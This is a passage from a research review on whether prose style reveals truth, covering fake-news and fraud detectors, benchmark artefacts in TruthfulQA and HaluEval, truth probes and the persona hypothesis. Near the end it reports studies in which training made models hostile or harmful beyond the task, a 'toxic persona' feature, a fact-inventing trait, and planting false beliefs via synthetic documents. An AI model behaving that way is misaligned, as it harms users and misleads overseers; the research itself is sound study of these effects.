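Suppose a detector responded only to partisan writing, flagging every article from the six hyperpartisan publishers and no others. Going by the journalists' ratings, it would catch 291 of the 299 faulty articles (97%) and wrongly flag 458 of the 1,264 true ones (36%). Its AUROC for falsehood would be 0.81 on the whole collection but 0.5 on the hyperpartisan articles alone, because it would give them all the same score.

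Przybyła presents the later results as a reply to Potthast and colleagues' conclusion that style-based detection of fake news doesn't work. The two findings are compatible, because Przybyła's labels apply to whole websites, while the BuzzFeed journalists labelled individual articles. Style can help identify unreliable sites without reliably showing which of their articles are false. However, Potthast and colleagues had only 749 hyperpartisan articles with factual content, so a larger collection might reveal a weak signal that they missed.

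Rashkin and colleagues looked for such a signal in single statements, using 4,366 quotations that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They kept each speaker's quotations together in one split of the data. Their best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.56 when sorting quotations into more true and more false, compared with 0.39 for always choosing the larger group. The classifiers could use any word, so some of this modest gain may come from the quotations' topics.

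### Fraudulent research papers

Scientific papers allow a stricter comparison, because journals impose much the same style on honest and dishonest authors. *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2014) examined papers by a single writer, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel. It compared 24 papers that investigators had found to rely on invented data with 25 genuine ones, all with Stapel as first author. The fraudulent papers contained more words expressing certainty (0.49% of all words, against 0.34%), more words about methods and fewer qualifiers such as "somewhat". A classifier that used these and similar features sorted 71% of the papers correctly. With only 49 papers, the margin of error runs from about 58% to 82%.

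*Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) found a weaker pattern across many authors. The study paired 253 papers retracted for data fraud with unretracted papers, matched on journal, year and keywords where possible. It scored each paper for obfuscation by adding up its jargon, abstractness and causal terms and subtracting its readability and positive emotion words. The fraudulent papers scored higher, with a Cohen's *d* of about 0.44, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. They also scored higher than 62 papers retracted for other reasons, such as ethics violations, so retraction alone doesn't account for the gap.

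A classifier built on the five measures was right 57% of the time and wrongly flagged 46% of the unretracted papers. Markowitz and Hancock cite an estimate that journals retract 0.007% of papers for fraud or suspected fraud. If that were the true rate of fraud, only about one in 11,000 papers the classifier flagged would be fraudulent. The true rate is surely higher, but not by enough to make the classifier useful.

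Nationality may also contribute to the difference. First authors at Asian institutions wrote 31% of the fraudulent papers and 17% of the matched ones, and many of them may have written in a second language. The researchers found no sign that the effect of fraud varied between continents, but this doesn't show how large the effect would be if both groups had the same mix of authors.

Commercial fraud may be easier to detect. Paper mills are organisations that produce counterfeit articles in bulk. In *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, Bless, Waldis and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.9 for their best detectors of these articles. They found that retracted papers repeat words more and contain distinctive phrase patterns. If a mill reuses its templates, its articles share a style that a detector can learn, much as a news classifier learns a publisher's style.

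### Hoaxes that imitate an encyclopedia

A Wikipedia hoax closely resembles the sober falsehood about the speed of sound, because its author deliberately imitates a reliable source. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined more than 21,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors had deleted as hoaxes. Of these, 301 had lasted at least a month and attracted at least five views a day. A classifier distinguished these successful hoaxes from real articles of the same age with 92% accuracy, but the most useful information came from outside the text. For example, accounts less than an hour old created a quarter of the successful hoaxes, compared with about 3% of the real articles.

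Kumar and colleagues then reduced the visible differences by choosing 64 hoaxes and 64 real articles with similar lengths, numbers of links and amounts of formatting. They showed people pairs of these articles and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time. The full classifier was right 86% of the time, while a version using only visible features was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

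The researchers had matched the articles on those features, so the 47% was expected. The features covered only length, links and formatting, so the hoaxes may still have differed in word choice. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) partly addresses this question. It pairs 311 hoaxes with real articles on similar subjects, and the two groups have nearly the same sentence length, word length and readability.

People's mistakes in the experiment were related to the articles' style. They suspected short articles with few links, although the hoax tended to be the longer article in each pair. One real article, about the Philippine radio station DXMM, was very short and clumsily phrased. It aroused more suspicion than most polished hoaxes, and only 31% of judgements about it were correct.

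The 86% figure also shows that a writer's reliability can be highly informative without leaving much trace in the prose. The classifier used how long the author had held an account and whether other articles had already mentioned the subject. A truth probe that uses only the text has no direct access to the author's record.

### What quality filters reward

Developers of language models usually filter out low-quality web pages before training, which affects how style and truth go together in the pages that remain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an influential filter. OpenAI trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish reference collections, including Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, then used it to score each new page from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the references. OpenAI kept a page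 if a random number from a steeply falling distribution exceeded 1 minus the page's score, so a page with a score of 0.9 had about a 42% chance of being kept, and a page with a score of 0.5 had less than a 3% chance.

This filter gives higher scores to pages that use the vocabulary of encyclopedias, books and popular links, in the hope that such pages are better in other respects, but it does not check facts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The filter also gave about the same scores to news sources with high and low ratings for factual reporting.

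That last result probably differs from Przybyła's, where a style classifier could tell trusted from untrusted sites, because the two classifiers learned to separate different kinds of text. News articles of any kind look more like reference text than a shop's product list or a forum thread does, so a filter trained to reject lists and threads is unlikely to detect a sensational tone. It would remove carelessly written text, whether true or false, and keep false articles written in a professional register. A model trained on the filtered text would have fewer sloppy pages from which it might learn to associate bad writing with error.

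Later filters select for something closer to knowledge. To build FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, Penedo and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to predict the ratings. Models trained on the pages it selected did better on exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is at best indirect evidence that the pages are more accurate, because text that covers more of the school curriculum would raise exam scores even with the same error rate.

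### What fluent machine-written text does to the cues

Every cue so far depends on unreliable writers producing their own prose, but a language model can write a false article in the same register as a true one. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects style-based detection. They built two sets of articles in which a language model had either completed or edited human text, sometimes for a legitimate purpose and sometimes to introduce false information. Style classifiers could recognise machine-written text but struggled to tell the honest uses from the deceptive ones. The model's style stayed much the same in both, though people may write differently when they mean to deceive.

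Language models can also disguise what people have written. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had a model rewrite fake news in the tone of outlets such as CNN and real news in the tone of tabloids. This produced polished false stories and lurid true ones, which ordinary datasets lack. The F1 scores of existing text-based detectors fell by as much as 38%, which suggests that they had relied heavily on tone. Rewriting can also blur or drop the details that made a story true or false, which may explain some of the fall.

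Machine writing can create misleading cues as well as remove them. Faye and colleagues suspect that the propaganda sites they studied used AI to write some articles. If the newspapers didn't, a classifier could have scored well by recognising machine-written prose, and it would also flag an honest reporter who used the same tool.

Many honest writers now use language models. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, tracked words such as "delves" that suddenly became common in research abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Honest and fraudulent researchers can now use the same few models to help write their papers, which should shrink the differences in readability and jargon that Markowitz and Hancock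 measured in papers from before 2014.

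## How accurately style alone could separate true from false statements

Most cues in human writing are weak, but a language model could combine hundreds of them. Its accuracy would depend on how strong and how independent the cues are. If the cues only help to recognise the kind of writer, accuracy would also depend on how often each kind is right.

### Adding up weak cues

Suppose a cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among both true and false statements, but averages *d* higher among the true ones. Pick one statement of each kind at random and subtract the false one's value from the true one's. The result also follows a bell curve, with an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

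AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For a cue with a *d* of 0.2, a typical size in research on lying, the AUROC is Φ(0.14), or about 0.56.

If the cues are independent of one another within each group, the best detector multiplies each cue by its own *d* and adds up the results. The two groups' average totals then differ by Σ*d*², and the standard deviation of the total is √(Σ*d*²). Dividing one by the other gives the combined effect:

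*d*(combined) = √(Σ*d*²)

Twenty independent cues, each with a *d* of 0.2, therefore have a combined *d* of 0.2 × √20 = 0.89, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. Doubling the combined *d* takes four times as many cues. An AUROC of 0.98 requires a combined *d* of 2.90, which would take about 210 such cues, or (2.90/0.2)².

Real cues overlap. An angry writer may swear, use capital letters and pile up exclamation marks, so a detector that counts all three is largely measuring anger three times. If *k* equally strong cues all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the combined effect is

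*d*(combined) = *d* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

With a correlation of only 0.1 between cues, the AUROC for twenty cues drops from 0.74 to 0.64. Adding more cues of the same kind could not raise it above 0.67.

Correlation between features doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017) simulated pairs of risk factors for a disease. When they held the differences between sick and healthy people fixed, the AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.770 as the correlation rose from −0.1 to 0.2. A very strong correlation could raise it again, because a classifier can use one measurement to remove noise from the other. For example, the number of sentences might be a weak predictor of honesty but help to correct a word count for how talkative someone is.

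Research on lying gives a rough check on these calculations. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples in which researchers had predicted deception from at least two cues. The predictions were right nearly 70% of the time, and accuracy hardly varied with the setting. If lies and truths are equally common, 70% accuracy corresponds to a *d* of 1.05 and an AUROC of 0.77, which is what about 27 independent cues with a *d* of 0.2 each would give. But those cues could include facial expressions, tone of voice and the general impression a person made, none of which are available in text. Newman's word-count classifier used 29 word categories, and its 61% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.65, or about eight independent cues.

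### What knowing the writer is worth

A detector might do better by recognising unreliable writers. The limit on its accuracy is the same however many cues it uses, so we can calculate that limit by assuming the detector identifies the kind of writer perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 statements come from reliable writers, who are right 95% of the time, and 100 from unreliable writers, who are right 60% of the time.

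| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable writers | 95 | 5 |
| Unreliable writers | 60 | 40 |

The detector gives every statement by a reliable writer the same high score and every statement by an unreliable writer the same low score. There are 155 true and 45 false statements, which make 6,975 true–false pairs:

- In 95 × 40 = 3,800 pairs, the true statement comes from a reliable writer and the false one from an unreliable writer, so the detector ranks them correctly.
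- In 60 × 5 = 300 pairs it is the other way round, and the detector ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 2,875 pairs, both statements come from the same kind of writer and get the same score. A tie counts as half.

The AUROC is (3,800 + 1,437.5)/6,975, or about 0.75. It would be higher without the ties. The detector wouldn't improve accuracy, because both kinds of writer are right more often than wrong. The best policy is still to call every statement true, which is right 77.5% of the time.

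In practice, a detector would sometimes mistake one kind of writer for the other. Przybyła's style classifier correctly classified 81% of documents from unfamiliar news sites. If a detector recognised the two kinds of writer that often, and its mistakes were unrelated to whether the statements were true, the AUROC in this example would be about 0.66. A detector that always identified the kind of writer correctly could also use wording to rank statements from the same kind of writer. If it did this as well as Newman's classifier detects lies, the AUROC would rise from 0.75 to about 0.81.

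A detector could reach 0.98 by recognising writers only if the mixture of writers were extreme. Even if the reliable writers never made a mistake, the unreliable ones would have to be right only 4% of the time. Hardly anyone is that unreliable about everything, though some people may be on one subject. A detector that recognised both an anti-vaccine writer and the topic of vaccines could beat the 0.75 ceiling, but it would be using the statement's topic as well as its style. An experimenter can also create the extreme mixture by accident, for instance by taking every true statement from an encyclopedia and every false one from a conspiracy forum.

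### Style in answers that models write

When one model writes all the answers, the writer doesn't change unless the model adopts different personas. *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin, 2023) tested whether style still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They had four sizes of GPT-3 answer the questions in TruthfulQA, then measured 220 features of each answer, such as the variety of its adjectives and the number of names per word. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, used only these features to predict whether each answer was truthful.

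The accuracies look respectable until one compares them with the share of answers that were false.

| GPT-3 model | Accuracy from style | Accuracy of calling every answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Davinci (largest) | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Only the classifier for Curie beat the trivial rule, by roughly four answers on a test set of about 160. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that their classifier often favoured one label. When they trained on TruthfulQA and tested on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, or did the reverse, accuracy fell to between 23% and 27%. That is roughly what we would expect if each classifier nearly always gave the most common label in its training data, since most of Davinci's answers were false in one set and true in the other. The study therefore gives no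 good evidence that style reveals a model's errors.

Answer length separates right from wrong answers better. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets, and their wrong answers tended to be longer than their right ones. Length alone gave AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Averaged over the three datasets, it worked as well as 10 to 13 independent cues of 0.2 combined. Hauch found that people's lies, by contrast, were slightly shorter. Some of the effect in the models may come from refusals rather than errors, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, and a refusal usually takes a sentence while a correct answer may need only a name.

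### Surface patterns in TruthfulQA

Many researchers train or test truth probes on answers that people wrote for a benchmark, and a habit of those writers can become a strong cue to which answers are true. TruthfulQA is the best-studied case. Its original multiple-choice version offered one correct answer among several incorrect ones, and Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, found that simple rules could often pick the correct answer without using the question.

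One rule eliminates any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. If one option says the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong, since each implies the other. The other rule picks the odd one out. Turner and Kurzeja labelled 256 questions by hand and calculated that combining the rules could reach 79.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for guessing. When they had a language model apply the rules, it reached 66.6%.

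These rules depend on comparing the options, so they provide little evidence about truth probes. A probe that scores one answer at a time can't identify which answer differs from the others.

TruthfulQA's creators responded quickly with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, matched for length and format where possible. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) describes this version and argues that models hadn't exploited the old flaw much, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. That is weak evidence, because guessing also scores higher on it, at 50%.

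The repair left negation as a cue that a probe can use. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured six features of each answer in the new version: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and the variety of its words. Logistic regression on these features separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715, without using the questions. Most of the gain over chance came from the two negation features, and without them the AUROC fell to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

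Negation is only partly a matter of style in TruthfulQA, because its questions tend to prompt people to repeat myths and the true answer is often a denial, such as that nothing happens if you break a mirror. But a probe that learned to favour denials would fail wherever the truth is an affirmation. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the internal vectors of nine small models, using TruthfulQA answers. They then applied it to 131 new pairs that reversed the cues, so that the true answer was short and positive and the false one was longer, hedged and opened with a negation.

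On these pairs, the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 27% of the time, compared with 63% on naturally written pairs. A score so far below 50% means that it was relying on a cue that now favored false answers. However, four of the nine classifiers stayed above 50%. Some of the reversed sentences are also oddly worded, so confusion about meaning may partly explain the failures. For example, the false answer about whether Napoleon was unusually short begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards".

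Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, leaving 476 of 790. On those pairs, the six features together have an AUROC of 0.528. Training on the remaining pairs raised Llama's score on the reversed pairs to 45%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. Other cues may remain, since the cleaning targeted only those six features.

The highest score without the questions comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers in the repaired version, and it was right 83% of the time. This score doesn't measure style alone, because a model that knows watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs can reject an answer saying they do without seeing the question.

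### Benchmarks with stronger cues

HaluEval contains correct answers and invented ones that ChatGPT wrote. In its question-answering part, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on this part, but only 0.544 without the features related to length. The table converts some of these scores into the number of independent cues of size 0.2 that would give the same AUROC. The conversion assumes bell curves, so the larger numbers are rough.

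| Text and cues | AUROC | Equivalent number of weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), six features | 0.578 | 2 |
| Mistral's own answers, length only | 0.693 | 13 |
| TruthfulQA, repaired version, six features | 0.715 | 16 |
| MedHallu (medical answers), six features | 0.821 | 42 |
| HaluEval question answering, six features | 0.973 | 186 |

Such cues can spread from one benchmark to another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, warn that a simple comparison of wording can match sophisticated detectors on HaluEval. Their own comparison reached 0.98, but it measured each answer's similarity to the reference answer, so it used the correct answer as well as style. They therefore put more weight on HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as freely written. Two probes on activations reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but all 22 detectors scored between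 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples are copied from HaluEval, and the six features reach 0.971 on those. The probes may therefore have succeeded on HaluBench largely by responding to length. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text comparison, which scored at chance on HaluBench, wouldn't have revealed this because it doesn't measure length.

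### Which probe scores style could explain

Weak, naturally occurring style cues could produce an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.75 on text from many writers, and perhaps 0.8 if the writers differ greatly in reliability. Some real results fall in this range. For example, the probes that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets were about 70% accurate on unfamiliar tasks, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.77. A score of that size doesn't rule out style as the cause.

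Weak style cues can't produce a score above 0.9 on ordinary prose unless the experimenter has drawn the true and false statements from very different sources. The most likely other explanations for such a score are an artefact, such as HaluEval's answer lengths, or a property of what the statements assert. Researchers can often distinguish between these two by comparing the probe's score with Garg's floor.

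Style is least able to explain the near-perfect scores on some templated statements. Sentences like "The city of X is in Y" all have the same style, and Garg's floor for them was no better than guessing. A probe that separates the true ones from the false ones must be using something about the pairing of city and country, which could be whether the pairing is correct or just how often the two names occur together in the model's training data.

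## How a language model could learn to represent reliable and unreliable writers

A truth probe could depend on the writer without reading style directly. A language model might combine style with other clues, such as a source's name or its earlier claims, to infer what kind of writer produced a text, and the probe might respond to that inference. For this to happen, the model must represent kinds of writer and use that representation to predict whether their statements are true, and the probe must read that representation rather than something else. Evidence for one of these conditions is not necessarily evidence for the others.

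### Why predicting text rewards inferring the writer

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. The next token depends heavily on who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs some representation of Barack Obama to predict one of his speeches, and of the participants' goals and writing styles to predict a forum thread.

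Reliability is part of this picture. Suppose a forum has the same equal mix of writers as the earlier example, with reliable ones right 95% of the time and unreliable ones 60%. A model that ignored the writer should expect the next claim to be true with a probability of 77.5%. A model that infers the writer can do better by using

P(true | text so far) = Σ P(true | writer) × P(writer | text so far)

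where the sum runs over the kinds of writer. If a post contains misspellings that are four times as common among unreliable writers, there is an 80% chance that its writer is unreliable. The probability that the next claim is true is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67. If the model could always identify the kind of writer, its average uncertainty about whether a claim is true would fall from 0.77 to 0.63 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

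Knowing how reliable a writer is improves a model's predictions only modestly. Identifying the writer helps more with predicting language, vocabulary, subject and spelling, so a model would learn to represent writers even if they were all equally accurate. Finding such a representation is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to predict whether a writer's claims are true. Pre-training also rewards learning the facts, because a model can't predict what a reliable writer will say about Australia's capital unless it has learned what the capital is.

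### The persona hypothesis

Joshi et al. (2023; formally published 2024) asked why researchers could recover the truth of statements from language models' activations, although nobody had labelled the training text as true or false. The web contains both facts and popular myths, so one might expect a model trained on it to repeat whichever claim is more common.

Their explanation assumes that text arises in two steps:

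writer ~ P(writer | persona)

text ~ P(text | writer)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". A persona is a cluster of similar writers, and each writer's beliefs and style shape the text. For example, the BBC and the *New York Times* might belong to one persona because they both write formally and agree that COVID vaccines are safe.

No writer is right about everything, so a model can't learn a general representation of truth by imitating a single source. It has to connect writers who are right about different subjects, which it can do through the features they share. For example, if a model has classed a page's writer as truthful because of the page's tone and accurate remarks about vaccines, it can predict that the writer will also be right about earthquakes.

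The hypothesis is that models infer the writer's persona from the text so far, represent it in their activations and continue the text accordingly. This would require truthful writers to have recognisable features in common, which is the second part of the hypothesis.

Those features could include formal prose, which would make the persona mostly stylistic, or agreement with known facts, which would bring it close to truth itself. Joshi and colleagues note that their definition would even cover a model that had learned from fact-checkers' verdicts in its training data. Because the definition is so broad, the hypothesis is hard to refute, and evidence for a truthful persona is not necessarily evidence that style matters.

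### Testing the hypothesis on misconceptions

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether they could predict from a model's activations that it would give a false answer. They gave TruthfulQA's questions to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, and used another model to judge its answers. They then fitted linear probes to Alpaca's activations on each question, before it had written any of the answer.

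The best probe, at layer 17, predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 was about 65%, averaged over truthful and untruthful answers according to their frequency. The score was higher with activations from later in the question. With activations from the instruction, which was the same for every question, the probe did no better than chance. Adding the answer improved the prediction only slightly.

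Comparing the probe with chance makes it look slightly better than it is. Alpaca answered only 39% of a test set truthfully, so always predicting a false answer would be right about 61% of the time, although this would give an F1 of only about 46%. Joshi and colleagues report that their probes were up to about 70% accurate.

They argue that topic alone doesn't explain the result, because the probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories. But it might still detect difficult questions, or questions that tend to elicit a myth. They themselves suggest it picked up the question's style or false assumptions. Either way, the probe predicted an error from the question, whereas a truth probe classifies a completed statement.

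Their other experiment tested whether truthfulness learned on some subjects carries over to others. They trained Alpaca further on 80% of TruthfulQA's questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BigBench. As controls, they instead trained it on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two general question-answering datasets. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The researchers acted as the human judges.

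| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift towards a truthful persona, because learning the truth about blood types and personality shouldn't teach a model about the climate. The improvement also appeared in whole categories they left out of training. Training on 20% of the benchmark worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests the model was adjusting an existing ability rather than learning many new facts.

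A model could produce much the same pattern through a simpler habit of denying whatever a question implies. It could learn this habit from a few examples because true answers in TruthfulQA are often denials, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. The habit would carry over to every category, but the model wouldn't learn it from the two control datasets. Testing the trained model on questions where the popular belief is correct would help distinguish a truthful persona from a habit of denial.

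The BigBench results partly address the concern that the model only learned habits specific to TruthfulQA, but they are less clear. Training on true answers raised the score by only 5 percentage points, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so there may have been no improvement. Training on false answers lowered the score by 23 points, which is too much for the margin of error to explain. Something general therefore carried over to BigBench, which could be an unreliable persona or simply the task of giving the popular wrong answer.

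### An artificial world of arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues couldn't change who had written Alpaca's training data, so they tested the second part of their hypothesis on data they generated themselves. They invented arithmetic operations, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operation's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, the correct result for 3 and 2 is 5, but writers who use the false meaning give 1. Each training example began with a token naming the writer, followed by an equation. The researchers trained small four-layer models from scratch on these examples.

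In one version of the data, two of the four writers used the true meaning of every operation at least 80% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each writer was truthful about a different set of operations, so no writer was truthful about all of them. The researchers then fitted probes to the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model would answer truthfully. They used half of the operations for fitting and the other half for testing.

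The probes worked better, and their performance varied less from run to run, when the truthful writers formed a cluster. This follows closely from the design, because a probe that recognises the names of two writers who are nearly always right can predict truthful answers for any operation, whereas names are no general guide when each writer is right about different operations.

The models themselves also generalised from one operation to another. In a second experiment, three writers appeared with all four operations and four new writers appeared with only three. When the training data contained a truthful cluster, the model gave true answers to the fourth operation for a new writer who had been right about the other three, and false answers for one who had been wrong about them. Without the cluster, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new writer, whose closest match in the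 training data had been wrong about the fourth operation.

These results show that next-token prediction can lead a model to infer a writer's reliability and apply it to an unfamiliar subject. They don't show that a model would infer reliability from style, because a token identified each writer exactly. Joshi and colleagues say they can't conclude that models have robustly learned the concept of truth, because they don't know what the shared features are in real text or whether those features are spurious.

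They also conclude that a model can distinguish true statements from false ones only if truthful writers form a cluster. The experiment can't establish this, because true and false answers were equally easy to compute in this world. In ordinary text, true claims might be simpler to model, for example because they fit together better. A real model could then learn to separate truth from falsehood without first grouping the writers.

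Another result suggests that the models represented the truth separately from the writer. Probes on the final layer recovered the true answer to an equation with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96% accuracy, whichever writer the example named. Control probes, which tried to recover the answer to an unrelated operation, reached no more than 48%. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the writer. They left to future work whether large models work this way. If large models do, their activations would contain both what is true and what the writer would say, and a probe could learn to detect either.

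### Learning more from reliable sources

A model might also use a writer's reliability during training, by learning more from sources that have proved useful. This would affect which claims it later treats as true, even when the source is absent from its input.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found this effect in an artificial task. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on made-up aliases for famous people. One training document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while another asked what xyz did and gave the answer "Queen". Every definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other never did.

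The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, without any questions about the new aliases. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared in several other models, including Llama-2-7B.

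The tag could outweigh the evidence about whether a definition was true. When each tag was accurate 95% of the time, the model learned the occasional false definition with the reliable tag better than the occasional true definition with the unreliable one. This difference disappeared when the tags carried no information. However, in one test the model learned definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. The model may have learned mainly to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

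They found a partial explanation in the direction in which each training example changes the model's parameters. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag changed the parameters in a direction more similar to that of the matching questions and answers, so learning such a definition also improved the model's answers about it. Why training created this alignment remained unclear.

Random tags are a much cleaner signal than real prose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They had Claude revise the text to vary how credible the documents looked. Citing well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference.

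Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the false belief on some tests. This result comes closest to showing an effect of style, but the researchers couldn't isolate the cause because the revision also made the documents more generic, and the largest drop came on a test that itself used highly technical language. Their design may also have hidden an effect of credibility. A source's reputation should matter more when sources disagree, but thousands of documents repeated the same claim and no other source in the collection contradicted it.

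### Personas in AI assistants

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2026, applies similar ideas to chatbots. In this account, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues say the idea is not original to them and that they don't know how completely it explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

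On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If developers train a model to give wrong medical advice, the advice makes a malicious or sarcastic character more likely, and the model may then behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Joshi and colleagues' training on false answers would likewise make an unreliable character more likely.

The best evidence that such changes depend on an inferred character comes from altering the context. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express hostility towards people. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer has this broad effect, since writing it is now a sign of obedience rather than malice. We would not expect this difference if the model simply copied its training answers. Repeating Joshi and colleagues' experiment with prompts that ask for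 popular myths would show whether their result depends on the same kind of inference.

Research on models' internals also supports the claim that models represent kinds of character and that these representations affect what they write. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that controlled much of this broad misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in activation space for several traits, including a tendency to invent facts, which is closer to unreliability. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find it easier to interpret representations left over from pre-training, which would make it seem that models reuse these representations more often than they do.

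Models are worse at inferring a character from a few examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Axolotl preferred words beginning with vowels, and Albatross replied only "yes" or "no" and always chose the wrong one. When later shown example replies, GPT-4o could identify Pangolin by name, but neither model was good at naming the other two. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. An obvious feature of style, such as the language of the reply, was apparently easier to connect with a character than a pattern of wrong answers was.

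Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not have known the right temperature. A model can likewise write something false because the character it is playing would say it, or because the model never learned the truth. A probe could find the correct answer in the model's activations only in the first case.

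### Whether models find sober writing more convincing

If models treated sober prose as a sign of reliability, they should accept a claim more often when it is written in sober prose. Experiments on how models weigh evidence have found little sign of a consistent preference for such prose.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models pairs of real web passages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with which passage the models found more convincing. Editing a passage to add scientific references or sound more objective had little effect or made it less convincing. Adding a line that said the passage was about the question made it more convincing.

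Those models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, and later results are mixed. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that false claims about a single fact misled models more when they resembled Wikipedia entries or scientific reference works. When the task required linking several facts, news reports and confident language were more misleading. If models generally favored reliable-sounding writers, the same styles should have been more misleading in both tasks.

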